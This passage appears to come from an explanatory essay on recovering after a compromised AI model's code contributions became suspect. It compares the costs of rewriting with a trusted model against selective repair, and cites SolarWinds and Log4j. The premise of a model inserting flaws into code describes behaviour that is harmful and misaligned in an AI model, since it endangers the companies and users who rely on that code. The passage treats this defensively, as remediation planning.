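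After a nine-month exposure window, code from before the model's release is still as safe as it was, and companies can restore old versions of many systems. They would lose nine months of features and security fixes, so they would have to reapply the most important fixes first. Companies may need to completely rebuild any systems that the attackers entered, even if most of the code is sound, because an intruder with administrator access could have changed anything. This is the best argument for expecting a very expensive recovery, but it applies only to systems with signs of entry, not to every system with suspect code.

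Rewriting has become cheaper because a trusted model can now do much of the work. Suppose it drafts replacements for the 20,000 suspect changes at $20 each, and people review each one for $300. That costs $6.4 million. Selective repair, which means reviewing the originals and repairing the flaws found, costs $6.7 million, plus $2 million in expected losses from the 40 flaws it misses. Rewriting is therefore $2.3 million cheaper before counting the faults each approach introduces. Rewriting introduces about 200 and selective repair four, so selective repair is cheaper overall if a fault costs more than about $12,000 on average.

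The answer can therefore differ between pieces of code. Rewriting makes sense for a short login check, where a missed flaw could be disastrous and thorough testing is easy. For a large, stable billing system, the company would probably do better to review the suspect changes and repair only what is wrong. It can retire software that nobody needs and isolate code that it can't soon clear or replace.

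The US government took a selective approach to recovery after SolarWinds, even though a capable state intruder had been inside some agencies' networks for months. Its $750 million request, according to the US Treasury, did not focus on "wholesale replacement of IT systems at this time". But the agencies knew which product had let the attackers in, and victims of a compromised model might not.

Selective repair leaves some flaws behind, perhaps for a long time. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, even though the library's name was public and the upgrade was free.
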